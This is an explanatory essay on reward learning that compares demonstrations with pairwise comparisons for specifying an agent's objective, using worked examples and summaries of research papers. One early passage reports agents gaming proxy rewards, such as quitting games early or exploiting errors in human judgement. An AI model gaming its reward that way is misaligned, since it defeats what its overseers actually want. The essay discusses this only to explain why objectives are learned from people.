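# Comparing imperfect behaviours or asking for the best one: two ways to specify an AI agent's objective

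## Two ways to tell an agent what you want

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as moving a robot arm, playing a game or answering questions. Somebody has to specify what counts as doing this well. In reinforcement learning, the usual way of training agents by trial and error, people do this with a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour. Training then pushes the agent towards behaviour with a high score. People can write the reward function by hand or let an algorithm infer it from what people do and say, which researchers call reward learning. Two kinds of human input are especially common. In a demonstration, a person produces an example of the best way to do the task. In a comparison, a person picks the better of two behaviours, even if neither is much good.

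### Why infer an objective from people

Writing the rule by hand works for some tasks. In chess, a win can count 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and programs trained on that rule by playing against themselves now beat every human. Most tasks have no such simple scoring rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The rule would have to calculate the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to calculate from camera pixels and joint angles how well an egg is scrambled.

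A designer can still write down an approximate objective, called a proxy reward, for the agent to optimise, and hope that it is close enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases where this went wrong. Some agents piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. In these cases the training worked as intended, but the reward rule was wrong. A learned reward function is also an approximation, and the survey notes that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement. Asking people therefore doesn't remove the problem, though it does mean that nobody has to write the objective as a formula.

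### A bicycle commute

Suppose an app plans rides to work for a cyclist, Nora. Each complete ride is a trajectory, a sequence of states (where she is) and actions (where she turns). The app measures two features of each trajectory, the minutes it takes and the kilometres ridden in traffic. Nora's true reward function gives each feature a weight, −0.1 per minute and −1 per kilometre in traffic, so she would ride up to ten minutes longer to avoid one kilometre among cars. She has never thought about it in those terms and could not state the weights if asked.

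| Route | Minutes | Km in traffic | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| River path | 30 | 0 | −3 |
| Main road | 20 | 2 | −4 |
| Back streets | 40 | 1 | −5 |

The river path is optimal and the other two routes are suboptimal. If the app wrongly concluded that Nora cares only about time, it would send her down the main road. Her regret, the true reward she loses compared with the best available ride, would be one unit. Wrong weights cause no regret if they still rank the river path first.

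Nora gives a demonstration when she rides the river path with the app recording. She gives a comparison when the app shows her the main road and the back streets on a map and she taps the main road.

### One model for both kinds of answer

People do not always pick the option that is best by their own lights. The standard way to allow for this makes good options likelier without making them certain. If a person with reward function r chooses from a set of options C, the probability of choosing option c is

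$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(c'))}$$

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β approaches infinity the errors disappear.

In Nora's comparison, the main road's reward is 1 higher than the back streets', so at β = 1 she picks it with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. At β = 3 the probability is 95%. Adding 10 to every reward would change neither probability, because each depends only on β multiplied by the gap between the rewards. An observer who sees only her choices therefore cannot distinguish a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. For the same reason, a reward function learned from comparisons has an arbitrary scale. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations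 in Atari* (2018), Ibarz and colleagues rescaled theirs at regular intervals to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, because training is sensitive to the size of the rewards.

The formula is much older than reward learning. One way to derive it is to suppose that a person perceives the value of each option with some random noise added, and takes whichever looks best at that moment. If the noise follows a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the exponential formula. For two options it is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which Christiano and colleagues liken to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Economists use the same formula for choices among many options, but Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the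 two fields, that they interpret the noise differently. In the economists' models the person chooses perfectly, and the apparent randomness comes from things the observer cannot see. If Nora takes the main road one day, she may have made a mistake, or she may have chosen correctly because she was late for a meeting, and the formula is the same in both cases.

How well does it describe real people? It is a convenient approximation. It implies that errors vanish when one option is far better than the other, and people are not like that: they misclick and look away. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are purely random, which caps the reliability of any comparison at 95%. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people who judged a language model's answers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after the developers had screened them. (The match with Nora's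 73% is a coincidence. If two labellers shared one reward function and every pair had the same gap, that rate of agreement would mean that each picks the better answer about 84% of the time.)

### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices

The formula fits comparisons naturally, since the person is visibly choosing between two options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) extends it to demonstrations by treating each one as a choice from every trajectory the person could have produced. Nobody lists these options, so the set is implicit, but the same formula applies. With the three routes in the table and β = 1, Nora demonstrates the river path with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²), about 67%.

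Jeon and colleagues call any behaviour that fits this pattern a reward-rational choice. Interpreting a new kind of feedback requires the set of options the person had and a way to translate each one into trajectories, which they call the grounding function. For demonstrations and comparisons the translation is trivial, because the options already are trajectories. When a person can switch a robot off, doing nothing translates into the trajectory in which the robot finishes what it was doing, and pressing the button translates into the one in which it stops and stays where it is. The robot can therefore treat a button press as a comparison between those two trajectories. A proxy reward also fits the pattern. The designer chose it from all the reward functions they might have written down, so the robot can treat it as evidence about the true reward function rather than as a definitive statement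 of it.

They also give a reason for using the exponential formula. Suppose we know only that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best possible reward. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the exponential one has maximum entropy, which roughly means that it adds the fewest assumptions. A larger ε gives a lower β.

Once an answer has a probability under each candidate reward function, an agent can use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about which function is right. Suppose the app gives even odds to two hypotheses about Nora. Under the first, which is true, a kilometre in traffic bothers her as much as ten minutes of riding. Under the second, it bothers her as much as thirty, so the back streets would score 1 higher than the main road and she would pick the main road only 27% of the time. When she picks it, the app's belief in the first hypothesis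 rises from 50% to 73%. Another such answer, about a different pair of routes with the same reward gaps, would raise it to 88%.

If Nora made no errors, each answer would become a hard constraint. By choosing the main road over the back streets, she accepts one more kilometre of traffic to save twenty minutes, so avoiding a kilometre of traffic is worth at most twenty minutes to her. Her demonstration also gives a constraint. She took the river path over the main road, spending ten extra minutes to avoid two kilometres of traffic, so avoiding a kilometre is worth at least five minutes to her. Her preference for the river path over the back streets adds no constraint, because the river path is both quicker and quieter. The weights that satisfy every constraint so far make up the feasible region, which here runs from five to twenty minutes per kilometre. With more features, the space of possible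 weights has more dimensions. If the reward is a weighted sum, each comparison still divides that space along a flat boundary and rules out one side.

### Where the two approaches come from

Learning a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Rawat and Rust trace related work back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a given controller is optimal for some objective, and to economists in the 1970s and 1980s who estimated preferences from people's choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as that of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They already knew that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.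 *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that this does no harm for some purposes, since its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Later versions dropped the assumption of perfect behaviour and adopted the noisy choice formula, often applying it to each action instead of to whole trajectories. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, which resembles Nora's app, Google fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%.

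Statisticians and psychologists had studied paired comparisons since at least the 1920s, but training agents on them is more recent. Kaufmann and colleagues credit two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, with introducing the idea independently in 2011. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, recast inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from demonstrations, as a problem of finding out a person's preferences. They also estimated how reliable the demonstrator was, and recovered preferences accurately even from suboptimal behaviour. Early systems that learned from comparisons handled small problems with hand-picked features. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to neural networks in 2017. Their human judges compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically answered in three to five seconds.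 Between half an hour and five hours of judging was enough to train agents on most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games in the study.

Language models now go through both kinds of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three methods that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning, the counterpart of learning from demonstrations, trains the model to imitate example responses. Preference tuning trains it to favour the better response of a pair. The newest method rewards correct answers in domains where correctness can be verified, and needs no human demonstration or comparison for each answer.

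### Who writes the menu

The two styles are more similar than they look if both are treated as choices. When Nora taps the main road, she is picking the better of two options. A comparison is therefore also an optimal choice, with some noise. It counts as a judgement about suboptimal behaviour only because the river path was not one of the options.

The two styles differ in how many options the person chooses from and who specifies them. A demonstrator chooses from everything the situation allows, which can be a lot. A robot that moves in one of four directions at each of twenty steps has about a trillion possible trajectories. Nobody has to list these for the demonstrator, and a perfect demonstration shows that the chosen trajectory is at least as good as all the others. But the algorithm has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess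 can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward. If Nora has never heard of the river path, her riding the main road is no evidence that she prefers it to the river path. A large set of options also takes a lot of computation, because the sum in the formula runs over every option, so in practice researchers approximate it.

In a comparison, the person asking the question chooses two behaviours and shows both, so the sum has only two terms. Each answer settles just one pair, but the asker decides which pair and can leave out the best behaviour altogether. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) builds its method on this freedom and contrasts it with approaches that ask for optimal behaviour. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because the options can also be restricted when someone demonstrates a behaviour. When a flood closes the river path, Nora's ride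 to work becomes a choice from a smaller set of routes, which she did not select either.

A demonstration ranks one trajectory against all others, while a comparison ranks any two that the asker chooses. Which method better identifies the true reward function may depend on whether we measure how much a single answer rules out or how much uncertainty would remain after any number of answers.

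## What an optimal demonstration leaves undetermined

Nora's ride along the river path gave the app a lower limit on how many extra minutes she would accept to avoid a kilometre of traffic, but no upper limit. Even if she rode the same route every morning for a year, the app couldn't determine whether her maximum was ten minutes or sixty. The upper limit came from her comparison of two routes she would not normally take.

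More demonstrations do not close this gap as long as Nora makes no errors and her options stay the same. Much of the case for demonstrations depends on relaxing one of these conditions.

### Each answer cuts the space of weights

Write Φ for the list of a trajectory's feature totals and w for the list of weights, so that the trajectory's reward is the weighted sum w·Φ. If an error-free person says that one trajectory is better than another, the true weights must satisfy

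$$w \cdot (\Phi(\text{better}) - \Phi(\text{worse})) \ge 0$$

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space (with two features, half of a plane). Its boundary passes through the origin and is perpendicular to the difference between the two feature lists. A comparison gives one such inequality, and a demonstration gives one for every alternative the person did not choose.

The feasible region is the set of weights that lie in every half-space. Since the scale of the weights is arbitrary, only their direction matters. With two features, we can therefore measure the remaining ambiguity as the angle, out of 360°, covered by the directions in which the weights could still point.

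For example, a household robot might have two features, the number of shirts it folds and the number of plates it washes. Its owner gives each a weight of 1. On a normal day the robot can choose from three behaviours.

| Behaviour | Shirts folded | Plates washed | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the owner demonstrates A. Measure directions from the shirt axis (0°) towards the plate axis (90°), so that the true weights point at 45°. A is at least as good as B only if plates have a weight of at least zero, which leaves the directions from 0° to 180°. A is at least as good as C only if two shirts and a plate are together worth at least zero, which reduces the range to an arc from 0° to 116.6°. Some of the remaining directions are odd. At 100°, a folded shirt counts as slightly bad, but A is still best because its extra plate makes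 up for the shirts.

Now the owner adds that B is better than C. Two shirts must then be worth at least one plate, which removes everything beyond 63.4° and cuts the arc nearly in half. If the owner had instead said that A is better than B, or demonstrated A a hundred more times, the arc would not have changed, because the first demonstration already gave that information.

The difference matters when the robot has time only for B or C. In 46% of the arc left by the demonstration, C ranks above B. A robot using weights from that part would wash one plate and leave the shirts, with a regret of 1. After the comparison, B ranks at least as high as C under every remaining candidate.

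A single demonstration still leaves less undetermined than a single comparison, 116.6° against 180°. The demonstration is equivalent to two comparisons, A over B and A over C, but these aren't the two most useful ones. A over B and B over C leave 63.4°, and together they imply A over C as well.

### A full ranking against the optimum alone

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) proved general versions of these observations in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They first showed that a reward function can make an expert's behaviour optimal and still be wrong about everything else. In their example, an agent has three actions, each leading to a different state. The expert takes the best action, and one of the remaining two is far worse than the other. A reward function that gives 1 to the expert's state and 0 to the other two explains the expert's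 choice perfectly, but it gives the good alternative and the terrible one the same reward. If the environment later changed so that the expert's action no longer led to the best state, an agent with this reward function could easily pick the terrible alternative.

Even a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any demonstration, since it makes all behaviour optimal. A strict ranking rules it out.

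Their second result is that a full ranking of all policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state) never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the optimal policy. A full ranking includes the statement that the optimal policy beats each of the others, so it imposes every half-space that the optimum imposes, and perhaps more. The region left by the ranking therefore lies inside the region left by the optimum, and the two may be equal.

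The third result concerns speed. Brown and colleagues calculate that removing x% of the wrong reward functions takes about

$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

random half-spaces. Each one halves what is left, so seven are enough to remove 99%. I would not lean on this formula for more than the first few comparisons, though.

The derivation assumes that a random half-space is equally likely to remove any wrong candidate. But candidates close to the truth disagree with it about very few pairs, so they are much harder to remove. With two features and boundaries at random angles, the average arc left after k comparisons is 360°/(k + 1). Seven comparisons then leave an average of 45°, which is an eighth of the circle instead of a hundredth. With many features the halving lasts longer, because k boundaries can cut the space into 2ᵏ pieces as long as k is no larger than the number of features.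 Brown and colleagues add that nobody can sample half-spaces at random in practice. Their algorithm, D-REX, ranks behaviours by how much noise it has added to them.

### Five answers or unlimited answers

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, applied the same geometry to four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections (in which a person improves on the robot's trajectory) and emergency stops. They studied machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the true reward function looks for a small set of examples that conveys it.

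They argue that unlimited comparisons leave a strictly smaller feasible region than unlimited demonstrations. The first step of the proof, which matches that of Brown and colleagues, is that each demonstration amounts to a set of comparisons between an optimal trajectory and others from the same starting state, so the full set of comparisons contains all of these. The second step concerns two suboptimal trajectories whose order the demonstrations do not determine. Some weights fit every demonstration but put these two trajectories in the wrong order. Comparisons exclude those weights and so leave a smaller region.

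The second step works only if such a pair exists, which Larian and colleagues assume in an appendix. This assumption fails if the robot's only feature is the number of plates. A demonstration of three plates over two or one then shows that plates have a positive weight, so two plates must rank above one. The assumption also fails with several features if all the behaviours lie along one line, for instance if each shirt always comes with a plate.

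With more alternatives, a demonstration can also settle the order of a particular pair. Suppose the robot could have washed three plates and folded nothing, a behaviour D with a true reward of 3. By demonstrating A, the owner now shows that giving up one plate for two shirts is worthwhile, which is what "B beats C" means. The demonstration alone leaves an arc of 63.4°. A full ranking of the four behaviours would narrow this to about 30°, because D over B removes the directions below 33.7°. So strict inclusion is normal when there are several features and many behaviours, but only the weaker claim of Brown and colleagues always holds.

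Larian and colleagues also measured the regions in a small gridworld, a simulated board where an agent moves from square to square. With five randomly drawn answers of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest region, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited answers, comparisons left the smallest, followed by corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Each demonstration contrasts the chosen action with all the alternatives in every state it passes through, so the first few narrow the region quickly and further ones soon add nothing.

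On this board, comparisons need more than twenty answers to overtake demonstrations. In an appendix, Larian and colleagues repeated the measurement for every number of answers from one to twenty, with 100 random samples for each. Demonstrations had the smaller average region every time. One demonstration already left only a very small region, and later ones barely changed it. Comparisons started with a much larger region and came close at fifteen to twenty answers. The reversal is therefore a result about the limit, and anyone who can ask only a handful of random questions would do better with demonstrations. The test used error-free answers and comparisons drawn at random, so a person who picked the pairs carefully might need fewer comparisons to overtake demonstrations.

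### One environment is not enough

Neither comparisons nor optimal demonstrations can reveal the weight of a feature that never varies. If every route in Nora's town is flat, the app can ask her to rank all of them and still learn nothing about how much she minds hills. Larian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a second environment allows a feature difference between trajectories that lies outside the span of all the differences possible in the first. Then some wrong set of weights fits every possible answer in the first environment but ranks a pair of trajectories wrongly in the second. To construct these weights, they take the part of the new difference that is at right angles to all the old ones and add a multiple of it to the true weights. This changes no ranking in the first environment, and a large enough multiple reverses one in the second.

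Layout alone makes a large difference to how much optimal demonstrations reveal about the weights. In a sample of 200 boards of two by three squares, each with the same two features, seeing all the optimal demonstrations would narrow the weights to a thin wedge on some boards and leave a wide range on others.

Their remedy is an algorithm, HSCOT, that first picks the environments that together expose the most constraints and then picks the answers to collect there. They tested it on two families of 50 simulated boards, one of plain gridworlds and one with lava to avoid. Ten boards in each family were held out, so the algorithm never saw them during teaching. The baseline spread the same number of answers evenly at random. On the held-out gridworlds, the rewards taught by HSCOT led to zero regret with every kind of feedback, while the baseline always left substantial regret. On the lava boards,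 HSCOT came close to zero regret.

These tests give little evidence about whether demonstrations or comparisons are better, since both did about equally well once the algorithm had chosen the environments. They differed more in how many environments they needed. In the gridworld, HSCOT needed 4.3 on average with demonstrations and 6.3 with comparisons. Under the random baseline, even emergency stops beat comparisons on the lava boards, because people stop a robot just before it enters the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch, so comparing them reveals little.

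### What comparisons cannot determine

Even a complete set of comparisons does not single out one reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged. No amount of that data can distinguish the original reward function from the changed one. Their analysis covers any reward function over the steps of a trajectory, not just weighted sums of features.

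Besides the scale of the rewards, error-free comparisons cannot determine the reward of a step that no trajectory in the environment can reach. Adding a constant to every step goes unnoticed too if all trajectories have the same length. (If lengths differ, it shows. A bonus for each minute on the bicycle would favour long rides.)

A less obvious change is potential shaping. Assign an arbitrary number h to each state, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

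$$\gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent collects a bonus when it enters a state and returns it when it leaves. Over a complete trajectory everything cancels except −h for the starting state. If all starting states have the same h, the total of every trajectory moves by the same amount, and no comparison between complete trajectories can detect the change. It does no harm, because potential shaping never alters which policies are optimal.

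Other gaps can lead to worse choices. Suppose the household robot can choose between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. The toss is better, with an expected reward of 2.5 compared with 2 for B. But the ranking A, B, C doesn't show this, because it gives only the order of the rewards and not the size of the differences between them. Weights that point at 20° fit the ranking and favour B. Skalse and colleagues point out that error-free comparisons can for this reason be insufficient even for finding the optimal policy when outcomes depend on chance. Comparisons between gambles would provide the missing information, and so would a demonstration in which the owner faced this choice and took the toss.

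Noisy comparisons, in which the human sometimes errs, reveal more than perfect ones, as Skalse and colleagues prove in general. Suppose the owner follows the noisy choice formula with a known β of 1 and answers the same questions over and over. She picks A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Those frequencies correspond to reward gaps of 2 and 1, and only the weights (1, 1) produce both.

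The same goes for demonstrations. An owner with β = 1 would demonstrate A 84% of the time, B 11% and C 4%, and the ratio between the last two shows how B compares with C. In this example, unlimited noisy demonstrations determine the weights as well as unlimited noisy comparisons do. With unlimited data, comparisons therefore have an advantage only over *optimal* demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues caution that these results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. If the owner's mistakes followed a different pattern from the one the algorithm assumes, the algorithm would infer the wrong gaps.

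Comparisons also help when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A policy depends only on the average reward, so demonstrations cannot distinguish rewards of 1 and 1 from rewards of 10 and −8. If X later becomes 90% likely, the first pair still averages 1, but the second averages 8.2. Skalse and colleagues show that when enough of the environment's probabilities change, a reward function learned from policies can be wrong by any amount. In a comparison, the person sees a trajectory in which X or Y has already happened, so their preferences can distinguish the two pairs of rewards.

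### Asking for the best behaviour somewhere else

The main defence of demonstrations is that the options can vary. If the robot's owner demonstrates the best behaviour on a day when only B and C are possible, the demonstration shows how B and C compare.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove, such as the scale of the rewards, from ambiguity that remains only because the experimenter has not yet tried the right environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a reward at another square, y, along the path. Moving the walls resolves this. In one rearranged maze the agent turns out to value y, and in another it prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven.

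An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few to estimate the reward of every state. Amin and Singh's procedure begins with a knockout tournament that pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in its current state or move to the other one, which shows which has the higher reward. With 64 states, six rounds find the best state and six more find the worst. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. The procedure adjusts α after each answer to find the point where the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. Ten rounds narrow this to about one part in a thousand. Each round tests all the relevant states in a single environment, so the whole procedure needs 22 environments.

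That number makes demonstrations look somewhat better than they are. In each environment the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state, so one "demonstration" contains dozens of separate choices. Each choice is between two options that the experimenter selected, so it is a comparison. The procedure shows that optimal behaviour can reveal everything a ranking can, but it relies on the experimenter controlling the options.

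Amin and Singh also tried a more realistic version, in which the experimenter could only place walls in a ten-by-ten maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. With a single maze, the best method they tried still misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. After 25 mazes chosen to shrink the feasible region as fast as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random.

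Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that cannot choose its environments and faces one task after another on a person's behalf. The person's general preferences stay the same while the tasks vary. The agent acts on its current best guess of those preferences, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the agent's choice falls short by more than a margin ε. Each such mistake restricts the possible preferences to a half-space whose boundary passes through the agent's guess, so it always removes a good part of the remaining candidates. With d features, the agent makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, however many tasks it faces. In the worst case, no algorithm can get below the order of d log(1/ε).

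This guarantees good behaviour, but not that the agent ever learns the weights. If the tasks never test a preference, the agent never learns it, but also never makes a mistake because of it. The scheme requires more than demonstrations, because somebody has to notice when the agent's behaviour is not good enough. That is also a judgement about suboptimal behaviour, though only a yes or no.

Uncertainty, like an altered environment, can reveal more about a person's preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers people who choose between two actions without knowing which is correct. For example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose the loss from treating a healthy patient is c, the loss from missing a heart attack is 1 − c, and the probability of a heart attack is q. The expected loss is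 c(1 − q) if the doctor treats and (1 − c)q if the doctor doesn't, so the best rule is to treat whenever q is at least c.

When the diagnosis is certain, every sensible doctor does the same thing, so an observer learns nothing about c. But if a doctor treats a patient who has a 20% probability of a heart attack and not one who has a 10% probability, then c lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and she considers a missed heart attack four to nine times as bad as needless treatment. Her optimal decisions reveal how she ranks two outcomes she wants to avoid, although nobody has asked her to compare them.

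Laidlaw and Russell also calculate how many decisions this takes. If the probabilities the doctor encounters are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 74 observed decisions are enough to locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If the doctor faced no uncertainty, no number of decisions would be enough. The result assumes that the observer knows the probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost, which people often don't do. But the method needs only records of decisions people were already making, and Laidlaw and Russell note that answers to hypothetical questions can differ from what people actually do.

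### When the ranking does not matter

An agent that will only ever act in the setting of the demonstration doesn't need the rest of the ranking. A household robot that can do A every day, for example, doesn't need to know whether B is better than C. Amin and colleagues point out that in their own problem, when the same task keeps returning, the agent can copy the first demonstration and behave optimally from then on, even though countless reward functions still fit. Skalse and colleagues likewise treat ambiguity as a problem only when the remaining reward functions would lead to different results in the intended use.

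However, the setting has to stay the same in every respect that affects the agent's options. A robot with a weaker arm than its owner may be unable to do A. An agent that slips off the demonstrated path may end up in a state the demonstrator never visited, where the demonstration gives almost no guidance. If the river path floods, Nora's app has to choose between the main road and the back streets, and her year of optimal rides is consistent with either choice.

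## How much one answer reveals, and how human error changes it

With the river path flooded, Nora's app could ask her to compare the main road with the back streets. If she sometimes errs, her answer shifts the odds without ruling anything out for certain. The app therefore can't use the size of the feasible region to measure how much it should expect to learn, because that measure assumes she makes no errors. Information theory measures how much an answer shifts the odds, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and gaining one bit is like halving a list of equally likely candidates.

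### Expected information gain

An unpredictable answer is not always an informative one. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, therefore write the expected information gain of a query Q as a difference between two uncertainties:

$$\text{gain}(Q) = H(a \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(a \mid w, Q)\right]$$

Here a is the answer, w stands for the reward weights, and H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p over the possible answers. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, which is how unpredictable the answer would be even if the learner knew the weights.

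Suppose a robot wants to know how fast its owner would like it to move, and asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second is better. It can't predict the answer, so the first term is 1 bit. But the owner can hardly tell the two speeds apart and is almost guessing, so the second term is also close to 1 bit and the gain is close to zero. A good question has one answer that is nearly certain under half of the candidate reward functions and another that is nearly certain under the rest. The first term is still 1 bit, but the second is close to zero, so the gain is close to 1 bit.

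Nora's case lies in between. The app's two equally likely hypotheses differ on which road she prefers, so the first term is 1 bit. At β = 1 she picks her preferred route 73% of the time, which leaves 0.84 bits of uncertainty about her choice even when her preference is known, so the expected gain is 0.16 bits. At β = 3 it would be 0.72 bits.

### Counting bits

A comparison between two behaviours has two possible answers, so each answer gives at most 1 bit of information. If the person answers correctly 90% of the time, the maximum falls to 0.53 bits. At 75%, it falls to 0.19 bits, a loss of about four fifths.

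Identifying one of a million equally likely reward functions takes about 20 bits of information, because 2²⁰ is about a million. That requires at least 20 comparisons from someone who never errs, about 38 from someone who is right 90% of the time, and about 106 from someone who is right 75% of the time. These counts are optimistic because they hold only if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly, and there may be no pair of behaviours that does.

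A demonstration can carry much more information than a comparison. If a robot can move in four directions at each of 20 steps, each step carries up to 2 bits and the whole demonstration up to 40. *Learning Preferences* (2022), a dissertation on teaching robots with comparisons, describes this difference as an important limitation of its approach, since a demonstration shows the person's action at every time step while a comparison shows only one choice between trajectories.

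In principle, then, one demonstration could single out a reward function from a million with 20 bits to spare. But much of a demonstration's unpredictability may have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose the person steers the robot across an open floor to a square ten steps to the right and ten steps up. There are 184,756 shortest routes. If all are equally good and the person picks one at random, 17.5 bits of the demonstration only record which route they picked. These bits appear in both terms of the formula and cancel. The steps also reveal overlapping information, because once the learner has worked out where the person is heading, it can predict much of the remaining route.

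### Why unreliable people favour comparisons

A demonstration can be less informative than a comparison when the person is unreliable, even though a demonstrator chooses from so many options. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They used a ten-by-ten board of squares in four colours, where a reward function gives each colour a value, and considered 1,000 candidate functions. For a range of values of β, they calculated the expected information gain of the best demonstration query, in which the learner chooses the starting square, and of the best comparison query, in which it chooses the two trajectories. The simulated person had the same β for both. Demonstrations were more informative when β was high, and comparisons were more informative when it was low.

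The high end agrees with Larian and colleagues, who found that five error-free demonstrations narrow down the weights more than five error-free comparisons do. Ghosal and colleagues explain the low end with a toy example. Here is a household version, with numbers chosen for illustration.

A robot controls the temperature, brightness, noise and humidity of a house. Its owner cares about only one of these and wants it either high or low, so there are eight equally likely reward functions, or 3 bits of uncertainty. The robot has one drastic and ten mild ways to raise each property, and the same number to lower it, for 88 options in total. For the property the owner cares about, a drastic change has a reward of 2 in the right direction and −2 in the wrong one, and a mild change has a reward of 1 or −1. Changing any other property has a reward of 0.5. In a demonstration, the owner picks any of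 the 88 options. In a comparison, the owner chooses between a drastic rise and a drastic fall in one property, which the robot selects.

| Owner's β | Gain from a demonstration (bits) | Gain from a comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| No errors | 3.00 | 0.25 |

An owner who makes no errors demonstrates the one best option, which reveals everything. But at β = 0.5, the owner picks that option only about one time in forty, and 77% of the time changes something they don't care about. Because there are so many mediocre options, an error-prone owner usually picks one of them, which reveals little. The comparison leaves those options out, and if the robot happens to ask about the right property, even the owner at β = 0.5 answers correctly 88% of the time.

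The comparison also has a weakness, because three times out of four the robot asks about a property that does not matter to the owner. This problem gets worse with more properties. With only one property, comparisons would do better at every level of error. In the version that Ghosal and colleagues plotted, the curves for the two styles cross near β = 1. That value does not generalize, because β is meaningful only relative to the size of the rewards.

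Greater reliability makes demonstrations more informative only if the candidate reward functions differ on which behaviour is best. The river path is best under both of the app's hypotheses, so Nora would most likely ride it in either case. At β = 1, her demonstration gives the app 0.14 bits, nearly as much as the comparison, because her occasional mistakes give some evidence of how she ranks the other two routes. At β = 3, it gives only 0.03 bits. If she never erred, it would give none, while the comparison would give a full bit.

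### Trusting people too much

The learner does not know β and has to assume a value. Suppose Nora, whose β is 1, taps the back streets by mistake. The probability the app assigns to the true hypothesis drops from 50% to 27% if it assumes the correct β, and to 0.7% if it assumes a β of 5. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β increases.

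Ghosal and colleagues ran simulations comparing a learner that always assumed β = 1 with one that first estimated β from a simulated person's 20 answers about reward functions the learner already knew. Both learners then received five answers about an unknown reward function. When the person's true β was well below 1, the learner with the fixed assumption had much higher regret. When the true β was above 1, the fixed assumption did little harm to the resulting behaviour, though the learned reward values were less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing a low β if no good estimate is available.

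One of their arguments for this advice is too strong. They state that if the person never errs, the true reward function is always a best-fitting explanation of the answers, whatever β the learner assumes. Nora's preference for the main road over the back streets is a counterexample. If traffic did not bother her at all, the main road would be ahead by 2 instead of 1, and at β = 1 she would choose it 88% of the time instead of 73%, so the false hypothesis fits her correct answer better than the true one. The advice to guess low is therefore supported mainly by the simulations.

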